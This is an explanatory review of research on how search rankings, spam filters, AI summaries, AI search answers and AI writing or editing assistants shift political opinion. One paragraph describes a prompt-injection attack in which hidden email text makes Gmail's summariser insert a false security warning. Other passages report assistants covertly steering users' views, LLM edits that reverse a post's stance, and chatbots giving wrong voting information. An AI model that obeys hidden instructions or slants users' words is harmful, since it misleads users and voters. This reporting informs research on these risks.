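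Studies in which people leave a platform remove the accounts a person follows as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who gave up Facebook for a few weeks in 2018 scored lower on an index of political polarisation. The drop depended heavily on a question about what news people had seen, and measures of warmth toward the parties did not change significantly. In the 2020 election project, nearly 20,000 Facebook users took part in an experiment on giving up the site for six weeks. Leaving seemed to reduce support for Trump slightly, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

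Affective polarisation in the United States has been rising for about four decades, longer than social media has existed, so feeds cannot have caused all of the increase.

### When everyone's feed changes

An experiment on individuals compares people who live in the same society. The participants all read the same newspapers, hear the same politicians and have friends whose feeds have mostly not changed. A platform that changes its algorithm for everybody changes those surroundings too.

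The difference can be written down exactly. Let Y(d, p) be the average attitude of people whose own feed is d, where 0 is the old feed and 1 the new one, when a proportion p of everyone else has the new feed. An experiment on a small group measures Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). The effect of changing the feed for the whole population is

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)]

The experiment measures the first bracket. The second is the effect on a person who already has the new feed when everyone else gets it too. An experiment of this kind gives no information about the second bracket, not even its sign.

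In the chronological-feed experiment, for example, participants saw posts from friends who still read ranked feeds and may have picked up topics and tone there. If all those friends had switched too, they might have posted different things. Stray and colleagues expect such effects to strengthen their own results. They cite research suggesting that less polarised people share less polarising posts, and they think politicians and journalists would write more constructively if the ranking rewarded it. That is plausible, but people who write for attention could also learn to imitate whatever a classifier scores as constructive, and the second bracket would then be smaller than Stray and colleagues hope, or negative.

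Outside researchers cannot change the feed for a whole country, but they can simulate the change. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. One part of the model estimates which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, and the other estimates which of those posts the user retweets. The researchers fitted the model to real retweets month by month, then changed the first part to imitate a chronological feed.

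With everyone on the chronological feed, users spread their attention over more politicians and outlets in every month, and the audiences of different political camps overlapped more. Retweeting fell modestly. The researchers also simulated warning users about manipulation techniques in advance and prompting them to think about accuracy, but neither noticeably changed how much the audiences overlapped. In this model, what people see affects the structure of the debate more than how carefully they respond to it.

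Experiments on individuals miss the effect on audiences, because the overlap between two audiences is a property of the whole network rather than of any one person. But the effect is on who retweets whom, and it may not change what anyone believes. The model reproduced real changes in audience separation only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61, and it usually overestimated the separation.

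Pisani and colleagues' simulation also assumes that nobody retweets a politician or outlet they did not retweet the month before. Its users therefore can't discover a new account, follow it and keep reading it after the algorithm is turned off. The algorithm on X seems to have had its most lasting effect in this way.

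## What search ranking, inbox sorting and AI answers do to beliefs

People scroll through a feed with no particular question in mind, but they use a search engine to find something out. Someone who looks up two candidates the week before an election may still be deciding how to vote. A biased ranking could influence that person more than a feed influences people who took sides long ago.

### Why the top results matter

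In an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, 91.5% went to the first page of results, including 32.5% to the first result and 17.6% to the second. The last result on the first page got 140% more clicks than the first result on the second page, though it was just one place higher. Psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson cited these figures in a 2015 paper on search rankings and elections, which Epstein (2023) attached to his testimony before a US Senate subcommittee.

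Eye-tracking studies have found that people concentrate on the highest search results even when lower ones are more relevant. Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025) write in *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* that few people look past the six or seven results that fit on a computer screen. When people choose news from a results page, rank matters more than whether they know the outlet, according to *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022).

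Epstein's group thinks that search engines' accuracy on factual questions teaches people to trust high rankings, which makes them easier to sway on matters of opinion. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the correct answer is nearly always at the top. People then carry their trust in the top results over to questions with no single right answer, such as which brand of guitar is best. In one experiment that Epstein describes, the researchers put the answers to simple questions at random places in the list, and biased political results then had less influence on the participants.

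### The search engine manipulation experiments

For the 2015 paper, Epstein and Robertson built a mock search engine that looked like Google. Every participant in an experiment could open the same 30 real search results, spread over five pages, and only their order differed.

Each of the first three experiments asked 102 people in San Diego about the 2010 Australian election, in which Julia Gillard ran against Tony Abbott. The researchers chose a foreign election so that participants would start without firm opinions. Participants read short biographies, said whom they would vote for, searched for up to 15 minutes, and then answered again. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first, another saw those most favourable to Abbott first, and a third saw a ranking that favoured neither. The fourth experiment repeated this online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. The fifth,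 held in India during the 2014 national election, gave each of 2,150 undecided voters a ranking that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi.

The main measure, which the researchers call vote manipulation power (VMP), is

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people who chose the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ is the number who chose that candidate afterwards. The percentages look large because the formula divides by the candidate's initial supporters instead of by everyone who saw a biased ranking. In the fourth experiment, 1,400 people saw a biased ranking, and the number choosing the favoured candidate rose from 701 to 961. That is a 37.1% increase, but the extra 260 people were only 18.6% of the 1,400. The last column below gives each result as a percentage of everyone who saw a biased ranking.

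| Experiment | Saw a biased ranking | Chose favoured candidate before | After | VMP | Gain as a share of all who saw one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1% |
| San Diego, second | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9% |
| San Diego, third | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2% |
| US, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |

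VMP also depends on how popular a candidate was to begin with. In India, the ranking that favoured Gandhi raised his support from 115 to 144 of 709 people, a VMP of 25%. The ranking that favoured Modi raised his support from 430 to 462 of 753 people, a VMP of 7%. Each man gained about four supporters per hundred people.

The American results are still striking for a few minutes of reading. But the Indian result, which is much smaller, is better evidence about real elections because those participants knew the candidates well and were in the middle of a campaign. Epstein and Robertson nevertheless concluded that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more". The Indian figure gets close to that, at 19.8%, only if they leave out 56 people who switched away from the favoured candidate. They argue that a search company could learn not to send biased rankings to such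 people. However, some people will change their minds in each direction whatever the ranking, so counting only the switches towards the favoured candidate would show a shift even if the ranking had no effect.

They also estimated how close an election would have to be for a search engine to decide it:

W = i × u × VMP

W is the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn, i is the share of voters with internet access, and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. If undecided voters start out evenly split, VMP applies to only half of them, but each vote that switches changes the margin by two, so the two factors cancel out. With 80% of voters online, 10% of those undecided and a VMP of 25%, W is 2%. With the Indian VMP, W is about 0.85%, which would still be enough to decide some elections.

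The formula assumes that every undecided voter who uses the internet sees the biased ranking and still holds the new preference on election day. Participants answered the final questions immediately after searching, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect may be short-lived.

### Replications and warnings

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the online experiment with 3,600 people, using the 2015 British election. VMP was 39.0%, close to the original 37.1%. A banner warning that the ranking favoured a particular candidate reduced VMP to 22.1%. Adding a label beside each result to show which candidate it favoured reduced VMP to 13.8%, apparently because people read further down the list. The effect disappeared only when the results alternated between the candidates.

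Without a warning, about 8% of participants showed any sign of noticing the bias. In India, only 0.5% did. The researchers asked whether anything about the results had bothered people, so some may have noticed the bias and not minded. People who noticed it unaided were not protected from it. In the 2017 experiment, VMP was 67.9% among those who noticed and 36.8% among the rest. Epstein and Robertson had suggested that people trust rankings so much that they take a bias as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better. People who noticed may also have read the biased pages more closely.

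Epstein and Li's *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024) reports the same effect on questions unrelated to elections and lists a number of full and partial replications. But Tim Draws and colleagues, who are independent of Epstein's group, reported in 2021 that among people with mild views on debated topics, attitudes changed by about the same amount whichever side the ranking favoured. People seemed to adopt the majority view among the pages they opened. The two findings may be compatible if rank changes opinions by determining which pages people read, since it would then have less effect on people who open pages from both sides.

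### Whether Google does this

Addady (2015), in *Researchers claim that Google could 'rig the 2016 election'*, reported the original conclusion as a claim about what Google could do. Epstein went much further in his 2023 testimony, *America's Digital Shield*, telling senators that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He said it could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024 if nobody monitored it. Google has denied the accusation and says it has never re-ranked search results to influence political opinion.

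Experiments on a mock search engine can show what effect a biased ranking would have, but not whether Google's ranking is biased. Epstein investigates that with a monitoring network that by late 2023 recorded what more than 13,000 registered voters saw on their own computers. This is a sensible way to study personalised results, since an outsider may see different ones. He says the recordings show extreme political bias.

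Finding that search results favour one candidate doesn't reveal why they do. If the pages that other sites link to most happen to favour one candidate, a ranking that counts links will too. That bias would be a side effect, not the owner's goal. Epstein and Robertson themselves suggested in 2015 that algorithms might already be influencing elections "without human intention or direction". Turning the bias into a number of votes also requires an assumption about how strongly it affects real voters, and the drop from 37.1% to 10.6% between the American and Indian experiments suggests that figures from unfamiliar elections are far too high.

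As evidence of intent, Epstein says that Google turned off the bias in its search results and stopped showing partisan reminders to vote on the day three senators wrote to its chief executive. But that was 5 November 2020, two days after the presidential election, when Google would have had little reason to keep reminding most people to vote, though Georgia still had two Senate runoffs to come. The timing is therefore suggestive at best.

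### What Google showed real users

Robertson later led a study of what Google shows people in practice, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023). Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. According to Northeastern University, the researchers analysed results from 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020.

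The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. They then compared the average score for strong Republicans with the average for strong Democrats. The preprint, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), had slightly different samples and gives these gaps between the two groups:

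| Year | News Google showed | News clicked in Google | All news visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.062 | 0.106 | 0.206 |
| 2020 | 0.037 | 0.096 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in what Google showed people was roughly the distance between The Washington Post and The New York Times, while the gap in what people visited was the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. Differences in age, other personal characteristics and search terms largely explained the small gap in results. Robertson and colleagues also found unreliable news sites on only 2.05% of results pages in 2018 and 0.72% in 2020.

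This is good evidence that Google was not tailoring news to each side. It does not test Epstein's claim, because a ranking that favoured Democrats equally for every user would produce no gap.

Other audits address that possibility more directly. *Novelty in News Search* (2023) summarises earlier work as finding that a few outlets dominate search results, that fears of personalised bubbles seem overstated, and that there is some evidence of a modest left-wing lean. The lean is hard to interpret because a search engine that preferred established newspapers would show it too. Google's results tend to include large national outlets, which score slightly to the left because Democrats share them more. Robertson and colleagues also warn that a score of zero does not mean neutral. According to Coghlan and colleagues, Google gives the people who assess its results a 168-page guide to judging them.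 The company's idea of quality therefore influences what people read, but this is very different from trying to get a candidate elected.

Search can also bring people to outlets they would not otherwise visit. *Search engine effects on news consumption* placed users on a political scale from 0 to 10 and compared the audiences that reached news sites through Google with those that arrived in other ways. The Google audiences were more politically mixed, with an average variance of 3.59, compared with 2.92 for the others.

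None of these audits measured beliefs, but Kevin Aslett and colleagues did in experiments published in Nature in December 2023. They asked some participants to search online before judging whether recent news stories were true. Searching made people more likely to believe the false stories, mainly when the search engine returned low-quality sources. This may be partly because people who search for the wording of a false story find other pages that repeat it. So real search results can mislead people even when they don't favour any side.

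### Campaign email and the spam folder

A searcher can always look at the second page of results, but someone whose email provider treats a message as spam may never know it arrived. Americans send nearly 10 billion emails a day, according to *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (Mac Ghlionn, 2026), so providers have to filter them with software.

Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, tested how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo filtered mail from candidates in the 2020 US elections. They created 102 accounts, subscribed them to the mailing lists of 236 candidates, and collected 318,108 emails over five months. On the accounts they left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones as spam. Outlook marked 75.4% of Republican emails and 95.8% of Democratic ones as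 spam. Yahoo also marked a larger share of Democratic emails, by 14.2 percentage points.

The providers were therefore biased in different directions, and their combined effect on the electorate would depend on how many voters used each provider. The age, sex and ethnicity the researchers gave the imaginary account holders made no difference.

Iqbal and colleagues checked whether the emails themselves explained the gap by comparing Republican and Democratic messages similar in features such as length, number of links and political topic. Gmail's gap remained above 40 points. But the researchers could not match the messages on how other recipients had reacted to each sender, which filters also use. If more people had reported Republican mail as spam, perhaps because campaigns wrote to people who had never signed up, a filter that did not use party information would have produced the same result.

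The researchers also tested whether users could retrain the filters. Opening every email made almost no difference. Moving messages out of the spam folder worked very well on Gmail, where the share marked as spam fell to 5.3% for Republicans and zero for Democrats after five rounds, but it had little effect on Outlook and Yahoo. Gmail's filter had the largest bias and was the easiest to correct, but only for users who checked their spam folder.

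Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission that Gmail's filtering amounted to an illegal campaign contribution. The commission dismissed the complaint in January 2023, accepting that the filter served a commercial purpose. The Republican National Committee also sued Google, but a federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2023 and an amended version in 2024. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned Google that partisan filtering could break consumer protection law. Google still denies any political bias.

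*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports a newer study of WinRed, the main Republican donation platform, by two university researchers, Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell. Between 30 June and 15 September 2025, first-time donations through WinRed fell 75% below normal among users of all three providers. An earlier drop, from February to April, affected only Outlook users. Ellis and Powell estimated that the two drops together cost Republicans 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million. That is about $820 each, which seems high for a first online gift and may include money the donors would have given later.

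The summer episode ended when Google stopped using a popular blacklist of suspected spam sources that had wrongly flagged some messages. If the other providers relied on the same list, one supplier's error affected the users of three competing companies, and users could not have avoided it by switching between them.

Google then made it easier for campaigns to reach inboxes. A programme that began on 8 September 2026 lets approved political committees bypass Gmail's usual spam filtering, according to *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026). Committees must verify themselves, meet security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. The change helps senders of both parties but does little for people who regard most fundraising email as spam.

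These studies measured where messages went and how much money they raised, but not opinions. Losing donations has a political effect because campaigns spend the money on persuading other people, but nobody has shown that sending more messages to spam changed what the recipients believed.

### Inboxes that sort and summarise

Language models now prioritize and summarize email as well as filter junk. In January 2026 Google announced an AI Inbox for Gmail, at first for a group of testers, that picks out important messages and lists the tasks they contain. It infers who matters to a user partly from whom they email most and partly from the content of the messages. Google also began automatically summarizing long email threads. Apple had added summaries and a section for priority messages to its mail program in late 2024.

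The clearest failure of automatic summaries so far involved news alerts. In December 2024 Apple's software summarised BBC notifications as saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself, which was false. Apple suspended summaries for news apps the following month.

Outsiders can also exploit email summaries to serve their own goals rather than those of the AI system or its owner. In July 2025, 0din, a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems, described an attack on Gmail's summaries. The sender hides instructions in an email as invisible text. When the recipient asks for a summary, the model follows the instructions and adds a false security warning that appears to come from Google.

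These cases show that summaries can mislead people, but not how often. No published experiment seems to have compared the beliefs of people who used a summarised inbox for weeks with those of people who used an ordinary one. This would not be hard to do, since researchers could give both groups the same mail and ask them what it said.

### Answers instead of links

Search engines are changing in a similar way. In May 2026 Google's head of search said that AI Mode, which answers questions like a chatbot, had more than a billion monthly users. In the On Point episode *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, which aired her announcement, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain said that about 60% of searches now begin and end on Google.

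AI is probably not the main cause of that figure. SparkToro, a market research firm, already put the American share at 58.5% in 2024, using data mostly from before Google introduced its AI summaries that May. Many searches, such as those for the weather, need no click.

A Pew Research Center analysis of 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025 better isolates the effect of AI summaries. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared, compared with 15% when none did. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of the visits where one appeared. Google does not show summaries at random, so some of this difference may come from the kinds of question that trigger them.

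An answer box can reduce clicks without clearly increasing persuasion. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) added a box with a biased answer above a biased list of results. People who saw the box opened 21% fewer results, but vote manipulation power (VMP) rose only from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference that chance could explain. The biased list was already so effective that the box could add little. Without the box, the shift came almost entirely from lower opinions of the rival candidate, which fell from 7.1 to 4.4 on a ten-point scale, while impressions of the favoured candidate hardly changed.

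Yiwei Xu and colleagues reported in late 2025 on an experiment that tested AI summaries on their own. About 2,000 people saw mock search results pages on debated topics, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. People's attitudes moved toward the position of the summary they saw, and moved further when it was at the top of the page than in the middle. This extends the findings on ranked links to AI answers, though attitudes were again measured only immediately after reading.

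AI answers also make claims harder to check. During the On Point broadcast, the host asked Google's AI Mode whether the Supreme Court's rulings on the Voting Rights Act were good or bad for democracy. It listed arguments on both sides, so it did little to steer the reader. But for the arguments against the rulings, it cited only an Instagram page, behind a tiny icon. A more conventional list of links still appeared at the side. Robertson and colleagues' volunteers had to choose among outlets, and their choices reflected their own preferences, whereas someone who reads only the AI's answer leaves that choice to Google.

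People can still influence the answer through what they ask. In experiments published in 2024, Nikhil Sharma and colleagues found that people asked more one-sided questions with a conversational AI system than with ordinary web search. A chatbot that agreed with them made the imbalance worse. AI search could therefore personalise what people read even if the company did not intend this.

AI answers may also reduce the number of sources. Roger Lynch, the head of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, said in a clip broadcast by On Point that he had told his teams to plan as if search traffic were zero. Publishers that earn less from readers may write less, which would leave AI systems with fewer independent accounts to draw on. This would affect everyone who searches, including people who always click on the links.

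### Wrong answers about voting

An AI answer can also influence people just by being wrong. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting in the November 2026 US midterm elections, NPR reported that month. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

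Anthropic said part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

The test checked only the answers, so it is unclear how many voters acted on a wrong one. But a mistake about a deadline can affect a vote more than a biased article can, because someone who reads the article may still vote for the other side, while someone who turns up a day late cannot vote. Chatbots' mistakes are also less independent than people's, because a chatbot may give the same wrong date to everyone in the state who asks, while a neighbour who misremembers it misleads a few friends.

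Errors of this kind do not necessarily help either party. They would help one if they were more common for a voting method that the other party's supporters use more, such as voting by post. Consistent errors about postal ballots could then lose that other party votes even if no answer contained a partisan statement, and an audit that checked only for political opinions would miss them.

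## What happens when AI writes, edits or explains people's messages

Feeds and search engines choose which texts people see but don't change the wording. Writing assistants do change it, so they may affect what the author comes to believe as well as what readers take from the message. Other tools add an explanation beside the message without changing it.

### Suggested replies

In 2015 Google began suggesting short email replies that a user could send with one tap. According to the company, an early prototype suggested "I love you" in reply to almost anything.

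In a 2023 study in Scientific Reports, Jess Hohenstein and colleagues tested suggested replies on pairs of people discussing a policy by text message. People who used the suggestions wrote faster and more positively, and their partners found them more cooperative. But people who suspected their partner of using suggestions thought less of that partner. Kenneth Arnold and colleagues had earlier found that people wrote more favourable restaurant reviews when predictive text leaned positive.

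### Autocomplete with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media was either good or bad. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word.

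People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, more than the 0.12 produced by seven weeks of X's algorithm. However, the survey came only minutes after the writing, and the researchers had picked a topic on which few people have entrenched views.

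Laziness explains only part of the effect on the writing. People who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant's view most closely, but the writing of those who spent four to six minutes also shifted toward its view. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

Keeping the assistant biased took two instructions. With a single hidden instruction, the model tended to go along with writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second one before each writer's latest sentence. An assistant without such instructions might mostly reinforce what a writer already thinks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what an assistant's owner could do than of what ordinary autocomplete does.

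It also did not measure what people had believed beforehand. Most of the same team measured this in one of two later experiments, which they published in Science Advances in March 2026 with Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University as lead author. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the fullest account.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before they began. On a five-point scale, those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The list had a smaller effect.

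About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. This is surprising because people who disagreed with the assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions, so a group that accepted none would probably have leaned against testing to begin with.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* says the assistant took the liberal side on the death penalty and genetically modified crops, and the conservative side on fracking and voting rights for felons. The attitudes of people who wrote with the assistant moved toward its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not change.

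Few people noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

### Why writing changes minds

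Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, and offered several possible explanations. One is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their words don't match their beliefs, which could lead them to believe what they have written. Another is self-perception theory, which holds that people without a firm opinion infer one from their own behaviour, in this case from the essay they have just written. A third is "biased scanning", in which writing about one side's arguments makes them easier to recall when answering the survey.

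The assistant had more effect than the list of arguments, so new information is probably not the whole explanation. Jakesch and colleagues also found that the writing leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas people persuaded by arguments should have shifted gradually.

The people who accepted no suggestions are hard to explain with theories that say people come to believe what they write. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible explanation. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions with an opinionated assistant. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out what they wanted to say. The writers then considered whether they agreed with the point on the screen instead of searching their memories for the next one. Topics that came up in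 the suggestions were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers accepted directly. Someone could therefore refuse every suggestion and still write about the subjects the assistant raised.

The writers felt in full control because they could edit anything. This may be why the warnings failed. A warning tells people to distrust the assistant's opinions, but it does not help them think of the points they would have made without it. Warnings seem to weaken some other kinds of influence. In the search experiments, a banner reduced the effect of a biased ranking, and labels beside each result reduced it further. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot openly arguing with people persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased.

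Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside each suggestion. As a simpler precaution, Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. The experiments tested neither idea. They also measured attitudes only in the short term, so the shift might fade within days or grow with regular use.

### Edits that should have kept the meaning

In these experiments the researchers created the bias, but Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, looked for bias in models instructed to preserve the user's meaning. They tested nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models either improved old Twitter posts or turned one-sentence arguments into posts. LinkedIn offered a similar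 button for improving posts for more than two years before dropping it in 2026.

To measure the edits, the researchers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They used five programs that convert a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Each program compared the text with the average of the human texts labelled "in favour" and the average of those labelled "against", using

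p = e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₀/τ))

Here s₁ is the text's similarity to the favourable average, s₀ is its similarity to the opposing average, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply p changes with the difference between them. If the two similarities are equal, p is 0.5. The final score averages the five results, giving more weight to the more accurate programs. It put 87% of the human posts on the correct side.

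The bias of an edit, β, is the post's score after editing minus its original score. For example, one feminist's wry post about wanting a better world scored 0.704. Llama turned it into a proud declaration that scored 0.965, so β was 0.261. An assistant that made every post more emphatic would raise the scores of favourable posts and lower those of opposing ones. The researchers sampled both sides equally where they could, so these changes should roughly cancel out, leaving only a consistent push to one side.

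They found such a push for nearly every combination of model and topic. When Gemma improved posts, it moved them toward "in favour" on five of the six topics in the Twitter data, and toward "against" on the sixth, atheism. The other model families mostly moved posts in the same directions, which fits Mazeika and colleagues' finding that large models have similar values.

The main analysis left out edits that moved a post to the other side of 0.5, because a user would be unlikely to publish them, but such edits were common. The table gives the share of posts that changed sides for a mid-sized Gemma model and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model tested.

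| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
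| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some of these edits reversed the post's meaning. Llama rewrote a post tagged #AbortionIsMurder and gave it the tag #ProChoice, and Ministral turned a joke about a climate change hoax into a call for climate action. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed a post's position much less often than Gemma did, so the problem may be less severe in some commercial products.

Tone could explain part of the pattern. If the posts against feminism were ruder than the posts in favour, an assistant that only made text politer would raise the score for feminism. Politeness could lower the score for atheism, because many of the posts labelled "against" express faith and gratitude. The score also responds to opinion. When the researchers gave Gemma increasingly conservative viewpoints to write from, its shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. But they acknowledge that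 human judges would be a useful check on the classifiers.

The researchers also asked each model to write a statement about each topic and scored it in the same way. Models that expressed a more favourable opinion of a topic tended to make posts about it more favourable, with a correlation of 0.41, which accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in bias. On atheism, however, the models spoke favourably but tended to edit posts against it, so an auditor who only asked models for their opinions would have predicted the wrong direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues then model how such edits might affect opinion across a social network.

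### What readers make of the writer

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used human readers in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version of each paragraph from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full text. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

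The writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. Readers who did not know an AI was involved then rated both versions on scales from 0 to 100. The AI's versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also made writers seem better educated, richer and more alike. All three models distorted impressions in much the same ways, and the distortion was smaller but still present when a model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

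This push is further toward the side the writer already favoured, so it resembles the flattering GPT-4o update more than the slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured.

Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, but warning them that AI tends to have this effect did not make them edit more or like the AI's version less. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the added extremity either. The researchers then had the model write several versions and used software trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's stance. This cut the added extremity by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The less extreme versions also seemed less clear and less confident, and writers like clarity and confidence. A company that trains its assistant on users' approval therefore has little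 reason to fix the distortion.

Röttger and colleagues also tested whether AI assistance affects readers. In a game with real money, readers could entrust up to 20p to a paragraph's writer, and they gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more than unassisted ones. AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. The paragraphs that the AI had distorted most moved opinions 2.87 points further, while those with little distortion had no detectable advantage. As with suggested replies, people seem to benefit from an AI's help as long as nobody suspects they used it.

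### An explanation beside the post

X publishes the instructions that Grok follows when a user presses "Explain this post", so Tsirtsis and colleagues could imitate the feature. They chose 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, each from a different account, and had Grok explain each post five times with access to web search. Each explanation had three one-sentence claims, making 1,170 claims in total. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as in favour of abortion, against it or neutral.

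For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and only 4% opposed it. The researchers defined support bias as

P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

Grok's claims supported pro-life posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often than they supported pro-choice ones (95% interval 9 to 38 points). Grok was also slightly more likely to contradict pro-choice posts than pro-life ones.

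To find the cause, the researchers repeated the test four times, each time removing one of the four guidelines in X's instructions. Only the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" made a significant difference to the bias. ("Based" is approving internet slang for saying what you think without caring who objects.) Including this guideline raised the support bias by 0.20, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.28. Without it, the bias was indistinguishable from zero.

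The guideline does not mention abortion, and its author may have wanted only a less conventional Grok. In that case, the pro-life slant came from how the model interpreted "mainstream". But a platform that noticed the slant could keep the guideline because of it, and people reading the instructions would not see a position on abortion.

The size of the bias is somewhat uncertain because an AI judge assessed the claims. GPT-5.4 may recognise pro-life claims more readily than pro-choice ones, and its 15 labelled examples included the same pro-life claim twice. This matters less for the finding about the guideline, since the same judge assessed the claims made with and without the guideline. The labels also count some factual statements as taking a side. One example in favour of abortion was a statistic showing that it is safer than childbirth, so a biased set of claims need not contain anything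 false.

The posts were from 2016. US abortion law has changed a great deal since then, and Grok might treat a new post differently from a ten-year-old one. The test also covered only one topic and did not measure whether the explanations changed anyone's mind.

Grok's explanations leaned the opposite way from the editing models, which mostly moved posts about abortion toward "in favour". The two biases might partly cancel out for someone who encountered both, but an X user who relied on the button would encounter only Grok's.

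### Helping groups find common ground

AI can improve a conversation without obviously pushing people toward one side. In a 2023 experiment on conversations about gun control, Lisa Argyle and colleagues had an AI assistant suggest more considerate wordings for a message before the sender posted it. The sender could choose one or keep the original. Recipients viewed the conversation more favorably, and opinions about gun control did not shift.

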